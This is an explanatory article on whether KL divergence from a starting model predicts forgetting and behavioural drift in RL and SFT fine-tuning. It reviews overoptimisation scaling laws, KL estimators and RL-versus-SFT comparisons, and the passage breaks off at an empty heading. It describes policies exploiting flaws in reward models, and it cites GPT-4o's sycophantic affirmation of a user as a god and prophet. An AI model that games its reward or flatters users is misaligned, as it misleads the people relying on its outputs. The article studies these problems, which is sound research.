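# KL divergence from the starting model as a predictor of forgetting and dispositional drift in reinforcement learning

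## What KL divergence, forgetting and dispositional drift measure

Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence is a measure from information theory of how much one probability distribution differs from another. A language model is a probability distribution over text, so researchers use KL divergence to measure how much a round of training has changed a model. After a model's first training on raw text, developers usually train it further to follow instructions, solve mathematics problems or use tools. This further training can make the model lose abilities it had before, which is called catastrophic forgetting. It can also change how the model tends to behave, such as how often it refuses requests or flatters users.

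Suppose a developer takes an instruction-following model and runs reinforcement learning (RL) on mathematics problems. The developer can't test everything the model could do before, because the list is endless, but already has everything needed to estimate the KL divergence between the old and new models on the mathematics prompts. Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) claim in *RL's Razor* that this number can largely predict one kind of change outside mathematics, forgetting. Judging the claim requires care over definitions, because published KL figures can differ considerably in what they measure.

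### Two ways to train a policy

RL researchers call a language model a policy and write it π(y|x), the probability that the model gives response y to prompt x. The model produces a response one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, and the probability of the response is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. The starting model, π0, is the policy before the training run.

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) takes prompts paired with example responses and raises the probability of those responses. Its loss, the quantity that training pushes down, is

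L(SFT) = −E[ log π(y|x) ], with y taken from the example data,

where E stands for the average. The examples can come from people or from another model. Chen, Razin and colleagues (2025), in *Retaining by Doing*, trained models of 1 to 8 billion parameters on the correct answers of a much larger one, Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct.

In policy-gradient RL the model writes its own responses, a reward function scores them, and each update makes the better-scoring ones more likely:

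L(RL) = −E[ A(x,y) · log π(y|x) ], with y sampled from π itself.

The formula is nearly the same, except that the responses are now on-policy data, meaning samples from the current model, and each is weighted by its advantage, A. A negative advantage pushes the response's probability down. GRPO (group relative policy optimization), the RL method behind most of the language-model results in both papers, computes A by sampling several responses to one prompt and comparing their rewards. For example, if two of five responses are correct, and correct responses get a reward of 1 and wrong ones 0, the average reward is 0.4. Each correct response then has an advantage of +0.6 and each wrong one −0.4, before any rescaling.

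### Two directions of KL

KL divergence is not symmetric, so there are two quantities to define for each prompt x:

Forward KL = KL(π0 || π) = Σ π0(y|x) · log[ π0(y|x) / π(y|x) ]

Reverse KL = KL(π || π0) = Σ π(y|x) · log[ π(y|x) / π0(y|x) ]

Both sums run over all possible responses y. Forward KL averages over responses from the starting model, while reverse KL averages over responses from the trained model. Both are zero when the two models assign the same probability to every response, and positive otherwise.

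A made-up case with four possible answers shows how far apart the two can be. The starting model gives the correct answers A and B with probabilities 0.4 and 0.1, and the wrong answers C and D with probabilities 0.3 and 0.2. The table lists four policies that training might produce, with KL in nats (the unit for natural logarithms).

| Policy | A (correct) | B (correct) | C (wrong) | D (wrong) | Reverse KL | Forward KL |
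|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0 | 0 |
| Mild run | 0.72 | 0.18 | 0.06 | 0.04 | 0.37 | 0.51 |
| Hard run | 0.792 | 0.198 | 0.006 | 0.004 | 0.64 | 1.61 |
| Switched run | 0.09 | 0.81 | 0.06 | 0.04 | 1.40 | 1.19 |
| Wrong answers gone | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0 | 0 | 0.69 | infinite |

The mild run and the switched run are both 90% accurate, but the switched run gets there by favouring an answer the starting model seldom gave. Reverse KL is twice as large for the switched run as for the hard run, because reverse KL grows when the trained model often does something the starting model did rarely. Forward KL is larger for the hard run, since it grows when the trained model abandons something the starting model did often.

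The infinity in the last row comes from the same weighting. Answer C contributes 0.3 · log(0.3/0) to forward KL, which is infinite. In reverse KL, the corresponding term is multiplied by the trained model's probability of zero, so it contributes nothing. Real language models never assign a probability of exactly zero, so their forward KL stays finite, but it can become very large, depending on how close to zero training pushes the probabilities of responses the model no longer gives. The same problem affects a definition in an appendix to *RL's Razor*, which describes an ideal set of training labels as the distribution with the smallest forward KL among those that put all their weight on correct answers. Under the definition as printed, every candidate has infinite forward KL whenever the starting model gives wrong answers any probability. Shenfeld and colleagues presumably meant the distribution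 in the last row of the table, which is the starting model's probabilities rescaled over the correct answers.

Many RL runs include a KL penalty, a term that subtracts reverse KL from the reward:

J = E[ r(x,y) ] − β · KL(π || π0)

The coefficient β sets the strength of the penalty on reverse KL. The policy that maximises J is proportional to π0(y|x) · exp(r(x,y)/β). With β = 0.05, the value Chen and colleagues used, and a reward of 1 for correct answers, the optimal policy in the four-answer case gives the wrong answers a combined probability of about two in a billion. Its reverse KL is 0.69 and its forward KL is about 9.3. Real runs stop short of this optimum, but the example shows that a penalty on reverse KL can do little to limit forward KL.

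That optimal policy also makes the terms "forward KL" and "reverse KL" ambiguous. Chen and colleagues treat it as a target and describe training as closing the gap to it. In their usage, SFT minimises "forward KL", KL(target || π), and RL minimises "reverse KL", KL(π || target). Lambert (2026), in his textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, uses the terms this way in one part of his chapter on regularisation but uses "reverse KL" for the penalty against the starting model in another. "RL minimises reverse KL" and "forward KL predicts forgetting" are therefore about different pairs of distributions. From here on, "forward" and "reverse" always refer to divergence from the starting model, and divergence from a training target is called "KL to the target".

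### What a reported KL figure depends on

Two KL figures computed in the same direction may still not be comparable, partly because KL depends on the prompts used to measure it. Training on mathematics may change the model's responses to mathematics problems a great deal and its responses to requests for poems hardly at all, so an average over a mixed set of prompts depends on the mixture. Shenfeld and colleagues measure KL on prompts from the new task because they consider the set of earlier tasks too large to sample.

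KL over whole responses also depends on response length, because the log-probability of a response is a sum over its tokens. An average of 0.01 nats per token comes to 0.5 nats over 50 tokens and 20 over 2,000. Chen and colleagues estimated forward KL on 100 evaluation examples per task and got values from 0.4 to 1,254.7, the highest of which cannot plausibly be a per-token average. For the small model Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, GRPO gave 2.6 after training on instruction following, 4.1 after general knowledge and 70.6 after arithmetic puzzles. Response length alone could explain much of this spread, so the last run did not necessarily change the model 27 times as much as the first.

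Researchers estimate these sums by sampling responses and averaging the log-ratio of the two models' probabilities, because there are infinitely many possible responses. Reverse KL requires samples from the trained model, which an RL run produces anyway, while forward KL requires new samples from the starting model. Averaging log(π/π0) over the starting model's responses estimates the negative of forward KL, not reverse KL. In large RL systems, the samples often come from a slightly outdated copy of the policy and need reweighting.

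The choice of estimator also matters. The plain log-ratio, called K1, is right on average but can be negative for a single response, even though KL divergence cannot. If the mild run gives answer C, for example, the K1 estimate is log(0.06/0.3), or −1.61. K3, a popular alternative from John Schulman, adds a correction that averages out to zero and keeps every estimate at or above zero. It gives 2.39 for answer C and 0.14 for answer A, and over all four answers it averages 0.37, the same as K1. But K3 can become very large for responses that the starting model often gave and the trained model almost never gives, because the correction contains the ratio π0/π.

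*Better Estimation of the KL Divergence Between Language Models* (Amini, Vieira and Cotterell, 2025) tests several estimators on GPT-2, a small model, after training it to write positive film reviews. Each estimated the trained model's reverse KL from the original on 512 prompts. Four estimators gave 6.76, while Schulman's gave 6.28. With a single sample per prompt, Schulman's had a standard deviation of 2.54, against 0.16 for the plain average. The rare samples that made Schulman's estimator unreliable were often negative reviews, to which the original model gave high probability. The paper's own estimator had the lowest standard deviation, 0.11. It samples a response, computes the exact KL over every possible next token at each position, and adds up the results.

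The choice of estimator also affects what a KL penalty does during training. *A Comedy of Estimators* (Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues, 2025) compares putting the penalty in the reward, as in early RL from human feedback, with putting it in the loss, as in GRPO. With on-policy data, K1 in the reward gives the correct gradient on average. K1 in the loss gives a gradient that averages to zero, so the penalty adds noise without systematically pulling the model towards its starting point. K3 in the loss, the usual GRPO arrangement, trained stably in the paper's experiments, but its gradient is biased and does not optimise the reverse-KL objective written above. Knowing that a model was trained with a KL penalty is therefore weak evidence about how far it has moved, so the KL has to be measured.

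Finally, a KL value depends on which model it is measured from. The "base" model in *RL's Razor* is Qwen 2.5 3B-Instruct, which had already been through instruction training, so the KL figures leave out whatever that earlier training changed. Lambert notes that the reference model in RL is most often the instruction-tuned model but can also be an earlier checkpoint of the RL run itself. A developer who switches to a later reference model partway through will log small values even if the model has changed a lot since the start. Adding up the values from successive stages doesn't fix this. Although people in the field say "KL distance", KL is not a true distance, and the divergence across two stages can exceed the sum of the divergences for each stage.

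### Forgetting and dispositional drift

Forgetting is easier to define. Take a set of tasks other than the one the model trained on, score the starting model and the trained model on each, and average the differences:

Forgetting = average over other tasks of [ score of π0 − score of π ]

The value is positive if the model's scores fell and negative if they rose. Shenfeld and colleagues tested their language models on six benchmarks, including MMLU (exam questions across many subjects), HumanEval (programming) and TruthfulQA (questions about common misconceptions). Chen and colleagues used the tasks they were not currently training on, a mathematics set and two safety sets, WildJailbreak and WildGuardTest.

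A combined benchmark score can misstate forgetting because a gain on one task can hide a loss on another. A model may also lose points on questions it can still answer correctly, because training has changed how it formats its answers. Shenfeld and colleagues raise this problem about their own benchmark scores.

A disposition is a tendency to behave in a certain way across situations, which is different from an ability. A model that can explain why a business plan will fail, but praises it because its owner seems fond of it, has the ability to criticize the plan but not the disposition to do so. Dispositional drift is a change in such tendencies that training was not meant to produce. Lambert describes a well-known example of an unwanted tendency in which OpenAI's GPT-4o, after an update in April 2025, affirmed a user's feeling of being both a god and a prophet. An exam-style benchmark probably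 would not detect that kind of change.

Drift in a behaviour is measured by giving the model the same prompts before and after training, chosen because they could elicit the behaviour, and comparing how often it appears. For refusals, the measures are the share of harmful requests the model refuses and the share of harmless ones it refuses by mistake. For flattery, the measure might be how often the model drops a correct answer when the user objects. Unlike a rise in benchmark accuracy, a rise in one of these rates isn't always good or always bad. More refusals may be an improvement or a nuisance depending on which requests are refused, and whether the change counts as drift depends on what the developer intended. Drift therefore needs a separate figure for each behaviour, because averaging across behaviours loses most of the information.

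Forgetting and dispositional drift are harder to separate in practice than in their definitions. Refusing harmful requests is a disposition, but Chen and colleagues include the safety sets as two of the several tasks in their forgetting average.

### Correlation, causation and dispositions

Three claims about KL tend to run together in discussion, and they need different evidence.

The weakest claim is that KL correlates with forgetting, meaning that training runs with a larger KL on the new task also tend to lose more performance on other tasks. This can be tested by plotting KL against forgetting across many runs. Even a reliable correlation would be useful for flagging runs that may have forgotten more.

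A stronger claim is that KL causes forgetting, so that holding KL down would preserve abilities. A correlation between the two cannot establish this, because a third factor could cause both. A high learning rate, for example, makes larger changes to the model at each step and could well raise KL and damage other skills separately. Testing the claim requires changing KL while keeping the task, the accuracy reached and as much else as possible the same. Shenfeld and colleagues write that KL "governs" forgetting but concede that they have no mechanism for it. *Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting* (2026) looks for one in the model's internal circuits, on the premise that KL between outputs does not fully predict forgetting.

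The remaining claim, that KL predicts changes in disposition, doesn't follow from the other two. A model could become more flattering while keeping every benchmark score, or lose half its programming skill and still refuse the same requests. Including a safety benchmark in an average forgetting score isn't enough to test the claim, because a strong correlation between KL and the average could come entirely from the other tasks. Testing it requires measuring each behaviour separately and comparing it with KL across many runs.

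## How reward overoptimisation scales with KL

Researchers first plotted outcomes against KL from the starting model to understand how training against an imperfect reward goes wrong, and only later applied the method to forgetting. In RL from human feedback, the reward usually comes from a reward model, a language model trained to predict which of two responses a person would prefer. Reward models make mistakes, and a policy trained hard enough against one learns to exploit those mistakes. The proxy reward, which is the score the policy is trained on, keeps rising, while the gold reward, a separate measure of what people really wanted, peaks and then falls. Overoptimisation is the stage after that peak. It is an example of Goodhart's law, which says that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

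Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) made the first systematic measurements in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Collecting enough human judgements to trace the whole curve would have been too expensive, so they replaced the humans with a "gold" reward model of 6 billion parameters. The gold model labelled 100,000 pairs of responses, always preferring the one it scored higher. Gao and colleagues trained smaller proxy reward models, from 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on those labels, then optimised a policy of 1.2 billion parameters against each proxy and checked the results with the gold model. Each policy started as a GPT-3 model that had been through SFT on human demonstrations, so KL is measured from that model.

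"Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization" compares two ways of optimising against a proxy reward model. The first is RL with PPO (proximal policy optimisation, a policy-gradient method), mostly without a KL penalty. The second is best-of-n sampling, which involves no training. It samples n responses from the model and keeps the one with the highest proxy score. This selection changes how likely each response is, so best-of-n also defines a policy with a KL from the starting model.

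One sample question in the paper is "What is full of holes but still holds water?" Among 10 responses, the one with the highest proxy score answered "a sponge", with a proxy score of 0.23 and a gold score of 0.48. Among 100, the top response answered "a tornado", with a higher proxy score of 0.90 but a lower gold score of −0.34. Among 30,000, it answered "a pothole", and the gold score rose to 0.55. Results for single questions are noisy, and the regular pattern appears only in averages over many questions.

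### The fitted laws and their peaks

Gao and colleagues write their laws in terms of d, the square root of reverse KL. R is the average gold reward, with the starting model's average set to zero:

Best-of-n: R(d) = d(α − βd)

RL: R(d) = d(α − β log d)

The coefficients α and β differ between the two laws and between reward models. This β is unrelated to the KL penalty coefficient, which is also written β.

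Each curve peaks where its slope is zero. For best-of-n the slope is α − 2βd, so the peak is at d = α/(2β), where the gold reward is α²/(4β). (A caption in the paper mistakenly gives the peak's position, α/(2β), as the maximum score.) For RL the slope is α − β log d − β, so the peak is at d = exp(α/β − 1), where the gold reward is β · exp(α/β − 1).

The paper shows its fitted coefficients only in graphs, so the table below uses made-up ones, chosen to behave roughly as the paper describes.

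| KL (nats) | d | Gold reward, best-of-n (α = 0.8, β = 0.2) | Gold reward, RL (α = 0.45, β = 0.15) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.60 | 0.45 |
| 4 | 2 | 0.80 (peak) | 0.69 |
| 9 | 3 | 0.60 | 0.86 |
| 16 | 4 | 0 | 0.97 |
| 54.6 | 7.4 | out of reach | 1.11 (peak) |
| 403 | 20.1 | out of reach | 0 |

Under these laws, best-of-n loses all its gains at four times the KL of its peak, and RL at about 7.4 times, whatever the coefficients. The KL at which RL peaks depends exponentially on the coefficients. Lowering β by 10% in the example moves the RL peak from 55 nats to 106, but moves the best-of-n peak only from 4 nats to 4.9. A KL limit that worked well with one reward model could therefore be badly wrong for a slightly different one.

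The best-of-n law is better supported than the RL law. Gao and colleagues chose its form using data up to n = 1,000, about 6 nats of KL, and it still held when they tested it up to n = 60,000, about 10 nats. They chose the RL form because it fitted and extrapolated better than the alternatives they tried. The RL form can't be right near the starting point, because its slope there is infinite.

Larger reward models did better. In the RL fits, α could stay the same for every size of reward model, while β decreased smoothly as the models grew. Gao and colleagues connect α partly with ordinary noise in the proxy. If the proxy equals the gold reward plus independent noise, and both are normally distributed with equal variance, then half of any rise in proxy reward is real improvement. Such noise slows progress but never makes gold reward fall. They attribute the fall in gold reward, and so most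 of β, to the policy moving towards responses unlike those the reward model trained on. For example, a reward model might learn that longer answers are better from data in which that was true, then keep rewarding length after it stops helping.

### The KL of best-of-n

For best-of-n, Gao and colleagues calculated KL from a standard formula:

KL = log n − (n − 1)/n

Suppose the starting model's possible responses are ranked by proxy score, and let u be a response's position in the ranking, from 0 for the worst to 1 for the best. An ordinary sample is equally likely to land anywhere in the ranking, while the best of n samples has probability density n · u^(n−1). The KL divergence of best-of-n sampling from the starting model is therefore the average of log n + (n − 1) log u over best-of-n samples. Since log u averages −1/n over those samples, the KL is log n − (n − 1)/n. With n = 16, this is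 2.77 − 0.94, or about 1.84 nats.

The derivation assumes that no single response has much probability. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) prove in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* that without this assumption the formula is only an upper bound. For example, if a model has two equally likely answers, best-of-n can at most choose the better one every time, so its KL never exceeds log 2, or 0.69 nats. The formula gives 1.84 nats at n = 16 and keeps growing with n.

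The error is at most 2n(n − 1)δ, where δ is the probability of the most likely response. At n = 1,000, this bound guarantees an error below 0.1 nats only if every response has a probability below about one in 20 million. That is plausible for long, open-ended answers but much less so for short factual ones.

The formula gives an upper bound on the KL of best-of-n, so using the exact KL would move the best-of-n curve left in Gao and colleagues' plots but would not move the RL curve.

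### Why KL alone does not fix the gold reward

That correction would widen the existing gap between RL and best-of-n. Gao and colleagues found that RL needed far more KL than best-of-n, both to improve gold reward and to overoptimise, though it also reached a higher peak gold reward. Best-of-n picks from the starting model's own samples, and its KL grows only with the logarithm of n. In RL, each update builds on the previous one, and without a KL penalty, KL grew roughly with the square of the number of training steps.

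You can't work out a policy's gold reward, or even whether that reward is past its peak, from a KL of 10 nats unless you also know how the policy was optimised. Gao and colleagues conclude that KL should not be used to compare the amount of optimisation between methods, because some changes to a policy raise KL without affecting proxy or gold reward, while a small, well-aimed change can alter behaviour substantially and add little KL. Shenfeld and colleagues, by contrast, report a single forgetting curve for RL and SFT, though they measure scores on other tasks rather than gold reward on the trained task.

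Within RL, KL was a much better predictor of gold reward. Gao and colleagues varied the KL penalty using a policy and a reward model of 1.2 billion parameters each, and found that gold reward depended only on the KL reached. A stronger penalty made the run settle at a lower KL on the same curve of gold reward against KL, which they compare to early stopping. The penalty increased the proxy reward at a given KL, but they measured no matching gain in gold reward.

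In an unpenalised run, KL and the number of training steps rise together, so the fall in gold reward could be due to either. A KL penalty separates them, and gold reward followed KL rather than the number of steps. It also followed KL more closely than it followed proxy reward. The curves for RL and best-of-n, however, looked much more alike when plotted against proxy reward than against KL.

If a KL penalty only moves a run along a fixed curve, as the result suggests, a developer could get the same gold reward by training without a penalty and stopping sooner. Gao and colleagues warn that the result may be particularly sensitive to hyperparameters (settings such as the learning rate). PPO also limits how far the policy moves from a recent version of itself, which slows the growth of KL from the starting model. Gao and colleagues don't know why this indirect limit seemed to cause less overoptimisation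 than an explicit penalty. Gold reward also doesn't measure whether a penalty protects abilities outside the trained task.

### Training directly on preferences

Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, looked for the same pattern in methods with no separate reward model. Direct alignment algorithms, of which the best known is DPO (direct preference optimisation), train the policy on pairs of responses in which one was preferred. The loss depends on this quantity:

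β · log[ π(preferred)/π0(preferred) ] − β · log[ π(other)/π0(other) ]

β is again the KL penalty coefficient, because the method comes from solving the KL-penalised RL objective. Each term acts as an implicit reward, so the policy is in effect its own reward model.

The experiments used DPO and two related methods, IPO and SLiC, to train Pythia models of 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts. They tested seven values of β for each combination of method and model size. GPT-4 replaced the gold reward model, judging whether the trained model's summary was better than the one in the dataset. For all three methods, the win rate rose and then fell as KL grew. In runs with loose KL limits, it often peaked after a quarter of one pass through the data.

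The RL law fitted these win rates with half the error of a quadratic in KL, but Rafailov and colleagues add that a quadratic in d, which has the same form as the best-of-n law, fitted about as well as the RL law. The results therefore support using the square root of KL and expecting a hump, but they don't show that direct alignment follows the RL law in particular. Plotting win rates against an estimate of forward KL gave a similar hump, so the pattern isn't specific to reverse KL.

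Model size mattered more in direct alignment than it had for Gao and colleagues, whose 1.2- and 6-billion-parameter policies peaked at almost the same KL. Under the same β, the 1-billion-parameter model moved much further from its starting point than larger models did and began to overoptimise almost at once, while the largest model trained with IPO showed little or no overoptimisation. One likely reason is that a small policy in direct alignment is also a small reward model, and small reward models also did badly in Gao and colleagues' experiments.

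Rafailov and colleagues argue that DPO overoptimises, even though it never queries a reward model on new text, because the preference data leave too much of the policy undetermined. Suppose there are three possible responses, A, B and C, all equally likely under the starting model, and the dataset contains one judgement for A over B and one for B over A. A policy that splits its probability equally between A and B has the same DPO loss as one that always answers C, although C never appears in the data. The reverse KL from the starting model is 0.41 nats for the first policy and 1.10 for the second, but the loss does not favour the closer one.

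Rafailov and colleagues also measured how well the length of a response explained the change in its log-probability during training. Length explained more of the change in smaller models and in runs with tighter KL limits. They suggest that models with less capacity or a tighter KL limit rely more on simple features such as length. If that's right, a model could still develop a noticeable disposition to write at length in a run with low KL.

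### Separating the KL budget from the data budget

In all these experiments the shape of the curve depends on the quality of the reward, and therefore on the preference data behind it. Gao and colleagues had already found that a reward model trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons was barely better than chance, and that more comparisons gave higher gold reward and less overoptimisation. Repeated passes over the same comparisons did not help as new ones did. Gao and colleagues also considered retraining the reward model on new labels during the run. If the run covers a total distance d in k equal stages, and the coefficients stay fixed, their RL law predicts an extra gold reward of βd · log k. In the made-up RL example above, four stages would raise the gold reward at the old peak from 1.11 to 2.65. This assumes that d adds up across stages, which is not true of square-rooted KL in general.

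They found no clean law for the amount of data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, propose one. In their model, the gold rewards of possible responses are independent draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. A policy has a KL budget K and learns about the rewards from M pairwise comparisons. A fraction p of all responses is relevant to any one prompt. The average gain over the starting model can then be no larger than

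σ · √( 2 · min{ K, log(1 + 2pM) } )

The KL part of the minimum comes from a standard inequality that limits the gain to K/t + tσ²/2 for every positive t. Choosing the best t gives σ√(2K), which explains why gold reward rises with the square root of KL at first. The data part comes from the number of responses compared. M comparisons involve at most 2M different responses, of which about 2pM are relevant to a given prompt. The data give the policy no information about the others, so its gain can't exceed the expected maximum of roughly 2pM normal draws, which grows only as the square root of the logarithm of the number of draws. Aouad and colleagues also construct procedures that come within a constant factor of the limit.

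If p is 1%, for example, 30,000 comparisons support about 6.4 nats of KL and 300,000 support about 8.7. This tenfold increase in data raises the ceiling on the gain by about 17%. Each additional nat of useful KL requires about 2.7 times as many comparisons.

To test the data part, Aouad and colleagues used a gold reward model of 70 billion parameters and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion, trained on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. They recorded the highest average gold reward that best-of-n reached with each proxy, for n up to 8,192. For the smallest proxy with noise-free labels, the square root of log M explained 99.2% of the variation in those peaks, compared with 80.3% for the square root of M and 57.1% for M. Log M explained 99.0%, so the two logarithmic forms are nearly indistinguishable for that proxy. The advantage of the square-root form was clearer for the larger proxies. The evidence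 comes from best-of-n and from reweighting sampled responses to imitate KL-penalised RL. Aouad and colleagues leave policy training and human preferences to future work.

The theory also doesn't explain why gold reward falls. Its best proxy is the expected gold reward given the comparisons, and optimising that proxy harder can only raise gold reward or leave it unchanged. The theory therefore predicts a plateau beyond the data limit, whereas a decline requires a proxy that is systematically wrong.

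Whether KL matters more than data depends on which is scarcer. While K is below the limit set by the comparisons, KL determines the achievable gain and extra comparisons add little. Above that limit, the data determine the gain and extra KL adds nothing. An experiment run entirely in the low-KL range would therefore make KL look like the only thing that matters. However, "data" here means the comparisons behind the reward, while in the debate over forgetting it usually means the examples the policy trains on, so the result is not direct evidence about whether those examples affect forgetting at a given KL.

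### Large rewards at small KL

So far, a small KL has meant a small effect on reward. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves that this fails if the errors in the proxy reward are heavy-tailed, meaning that extreme values become rare more slowly than under any exponential decay. In that case, a policy can have an arbitrarily high average proxy reward while its reverse KL from the starting model is arbitrarily close to zero, and its gold reward need not be any better than the starting model's.

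A policy can raise its average reward a lot with little KL from the starting model by making extremely high-scoring responses slightly more common. Suppose the chance that a response from the starting model scores above x is 1/x³, for x of at least 1, which makes the average score 1.5. A policy that gives responses scoring above 1,000 a total probability of 1%, and otherwise behaves like the starting model, has an average score of about 16.5 and a KL of 0.15 nats. A policy that instead gives responses scoring above one million a total probability of 0.01% has an average score of about 150 and a KL of only 0.003 nats. Continuing to raise the threshold and lower the probability in this way makes the average score arbitrarily large and brings the KL arbitrarily close to zero.

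This doesn't work with light tails. If the chance of scoring above x were e^(−x), putting 1% of the probability above 1,000 would require a KL of about 9.9 nats. Kwa and colleagues prove that with a light-tailed reward, limiting KL limits the average reward. They also prove that if the errors are light-tailed and independent of true quality, and quality has no upper limit, gold reward rises without bound as the KL penalty weakens.

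The theorem shows that such policies exist, but not that training would find them. Kwa and colleagues think an RL run with an ordinary penalty would more likely increase both reward and KL. Their result also doesn't apply to bounded rewards. RL on mathematics problems with a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one has no tail to exploit, so a policy can't reach high reward at tiny KL in this way.

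The two learned reward models that Kwa and colleagues tested, one based on Pythia 1.4B and the other Starling 7B-alpha, mostly looked light-tailed. Starling's scores for 16,000 responses written by a Llama chat model were roughly normal, but its scores for random token strings were ambiguous. Kwa and colleagues also searched for token sequences that Starling would score extremely highly. The best one scored only 1.9 points above average, and it was so improbable that producing it 1% of the time would require a KL divergence of 13.35 nats and raise the average score by only about 0.02.

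This is reassuring about those two models, which are small by current standards. The search covered a tiny part of the possible sequences, and a light-tailed reward suggests, but does not prove, that the errors are light-tailed. Rewards that don't come from a reward model could also behave differently. Kwa and colleagues give the example of a stock-trading agent rewarded by profit, since financial returns are known to be heavy-tailed.

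If reward models have light tails, and light-tailed errors that are independent of quality do no lasting harm, gold reward should not have fallen in Gao and colleagues' experiments, but it did. OpenAI's reward models might have had heavier tails, but Kwa and colleagues think it more likely that the errors depend on quality. In their example, the proxy is right on average at every level of quality, but it scores very good and very bad responses exactly and mediocre ones noisily. If the noise is large enough, nearly all of the very highest proxy scores belong to mediocre responses whose errors happened to be large and positive, and selecting harder for proxy reward brings average quality back down to where it started.

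## Whether reinforcement learning forgets less than supervised fine-tuning

Forgetting is the loss of abilities a model already had outside the task it is learning, which gold reward doesn't measure. In 2025, several research groups found that when RL and SFT teach a model a new task about equally well, SFT usually causes more forgetting. Matching performance on the new task matters because a model can forget very little simply by learning very little.

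### The main comparisons

Shenfeld and colleagues trained dozens of models with reinforcement learning and dozens with supervised fine-tuning, varying settings such as the learning rate and batch size. They plotted each model's accuracy on the new task against its score on older benchmarks and found each method's Pareto frontier, the runs that no other run of that method beats on both measures. They then fitted an exponential curve to the runs within two points of each frontier. The curves therefore compare the best runs of each method, not the typical ones.

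In three of the four tasks, Qwen 2.5 3B-Instruct learned to solve mathematics problems, answer chemistry questions or call software tools. SFT and RL used the same prompts. The RL runs used GRPO with a reward of 1 for success and 0 for failure, and no KL penalty. The other three of the six benchmarks for older abilities were HellaSwag and Winogrande, which test common sense, and IFEval, which tests whether a model follows explicit instructions.

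As the RL models got better at the new task, their scores on the older benchmarks barely changed. The SFT models did not improve without losing older abilities. The difference was largest in mathematics, where even a small gain from SFT came with a sharp drop on the older benchmarks. On the chemistry and tool-use tasks, SFT models kept some of their older abilities while their new-task accuracy was modest, then lost them quickly as that accuracy neared the top of its range.

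The fourth task used OpenVLA, a 7-billion-parameter model that controls a robot arm from camera images and written instructions. The model learned to pick up a can in a simulator, and Shenfeld and colleagues measured forgetting by how well it could still open and close drawers. RL again gave the better trade-off, although this is a narrow test of forgetting.

They also tested whether larger models avoid forgetting by repeating the SFT runs on the chemistry questions with Qwen 2.5 models of 3, 7 and 14 billion parameters. The larger models started with better general abilities but still lost a substantial part of them in reaching high accuracy. The test did not include RL, so it doesn't show whether RL keeps its advantage at 14 billion parameters.

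Chen and colleagues trained somewhat larger models, from the Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 families, on instruction following (IFEval), general knowledge (MMLU) or arithmetic puzzles (Countdown, which involves combining given numbers to reach a target). The SFT models learned from a much larger Llama model, and the RL models used GRPO with a KL penalty. The table gives the gains and losses for the two largest models in percentage points. "Loss" is the average fall on the other tasks, so a negative loss is an improvement.

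| Model | Trained on | SFT gain | SFT loss | GRPO gain | GRPO loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | Instruction following | 25.2 | 27.8 | 18.4 | 3.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | General knowledge | 11.1 | 38.5 | 14.6 | −0.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Arithmetic puzzles | 25.5 | 36.4 | 60.4 | −0.5 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | Instruction following | 24.2 | 5.6 | 17.0 | 0.2 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | General knowledge | 9.4 | 14.6 | 8.4 | 0.2 |
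| Qwen 2.5 7B | Arithmetic puzzles | 10.4 | 29.2 | 29.2 | −0.3 |

On the arithmetic puzzles, GRPO learned far more than SFT and still lost nothing on average, so its low forgetting there can't be a side effect of learning less. The instruction-following results are less clear because SFT gained about 7 points more than GRPO on both models, and some of its extra loss might result from that extra gain. SFT's loss with Qwen was only 5.6 points, which shows how much forgetting under SFT can vary between models.

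A model can forget how to solve some problems even when its average loss is near zero. *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale* (2025) describes earlier work in which both RL-trained and instruction-tuned models could no longer solve some problems they had solved at earlier checkpoints.

*Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?* (Huan, Li and colleagues, 2025) compares RL and SFT on a larger model, using the same mathematics questions and the same starting model, Qwen3-14B-Base, for both. The SFT runs trained on solutions written by Qwen3-32B, keeping only those with correct final answers. The RL run used GRPO with a reward for the correct answer. RL raised the average score on four mathematics benchmarks from 27.7% to 53.8%, and the better of two SFT runs raised it to 49.8%. On four benchmarks of tasks that need little reasoning, such as answering questions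 in a conversation, the average rose from 45.7% to 53.2% after RL and fell to 21.1% after that SFT run.

Huan and colleagues also evaluated more than 20 publicly available reasoning models and found that math gains transferred to other tasks more reliably in the RL-trained ones. Those models differ in many other ways, including their training data, so the controlled comparison is stronger evidence.

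Developers often train a model on several tasks in turn. In *Reinforcement Fine-Tuning Naturally Mitigates Forgetting in Continual Post-Training*, Lai, Zhao and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B-Instruct, which takes images and text, on seven sets of questions about images, one after another, using either SFT or GRPO. The average drop from a task's best accuracy during the sequence to its final accuracy was 10.4 points for SFT and 2.3 for GRPO. On ScienceQA, a set of school science questions, the SFT model dropped from 95.2% to 76.1%, below the 90.5% it had scored before any of this training. The GRPO model dropped from 95.6% to 93.0%.

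In this experiment, GRPO learned PathVQA, a set of questions about medical images, less well than SFT did. The starting model scored 21.8%, the final SFT model 62.2% and the final GRPO model 41.3%. GRPO still finished with the higher average over all seven tasks, 60.0% against 54.0%. Other RL methods preserved general abilities less reliably. Lai and colleagues also tested the models on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, with a prompt asking for reasoning before the answer. A model trained with an RL method called ReMax lost 12.1 points, compared with 16.9 for SFT, while the GRPO model gained 0.8.

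More recently, *SFT-as-Context Mitigates Forgetting in Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) also reports a large drop in general capabilities after SFT, averaging 33.2 points.

### Lost abilities and changed formats

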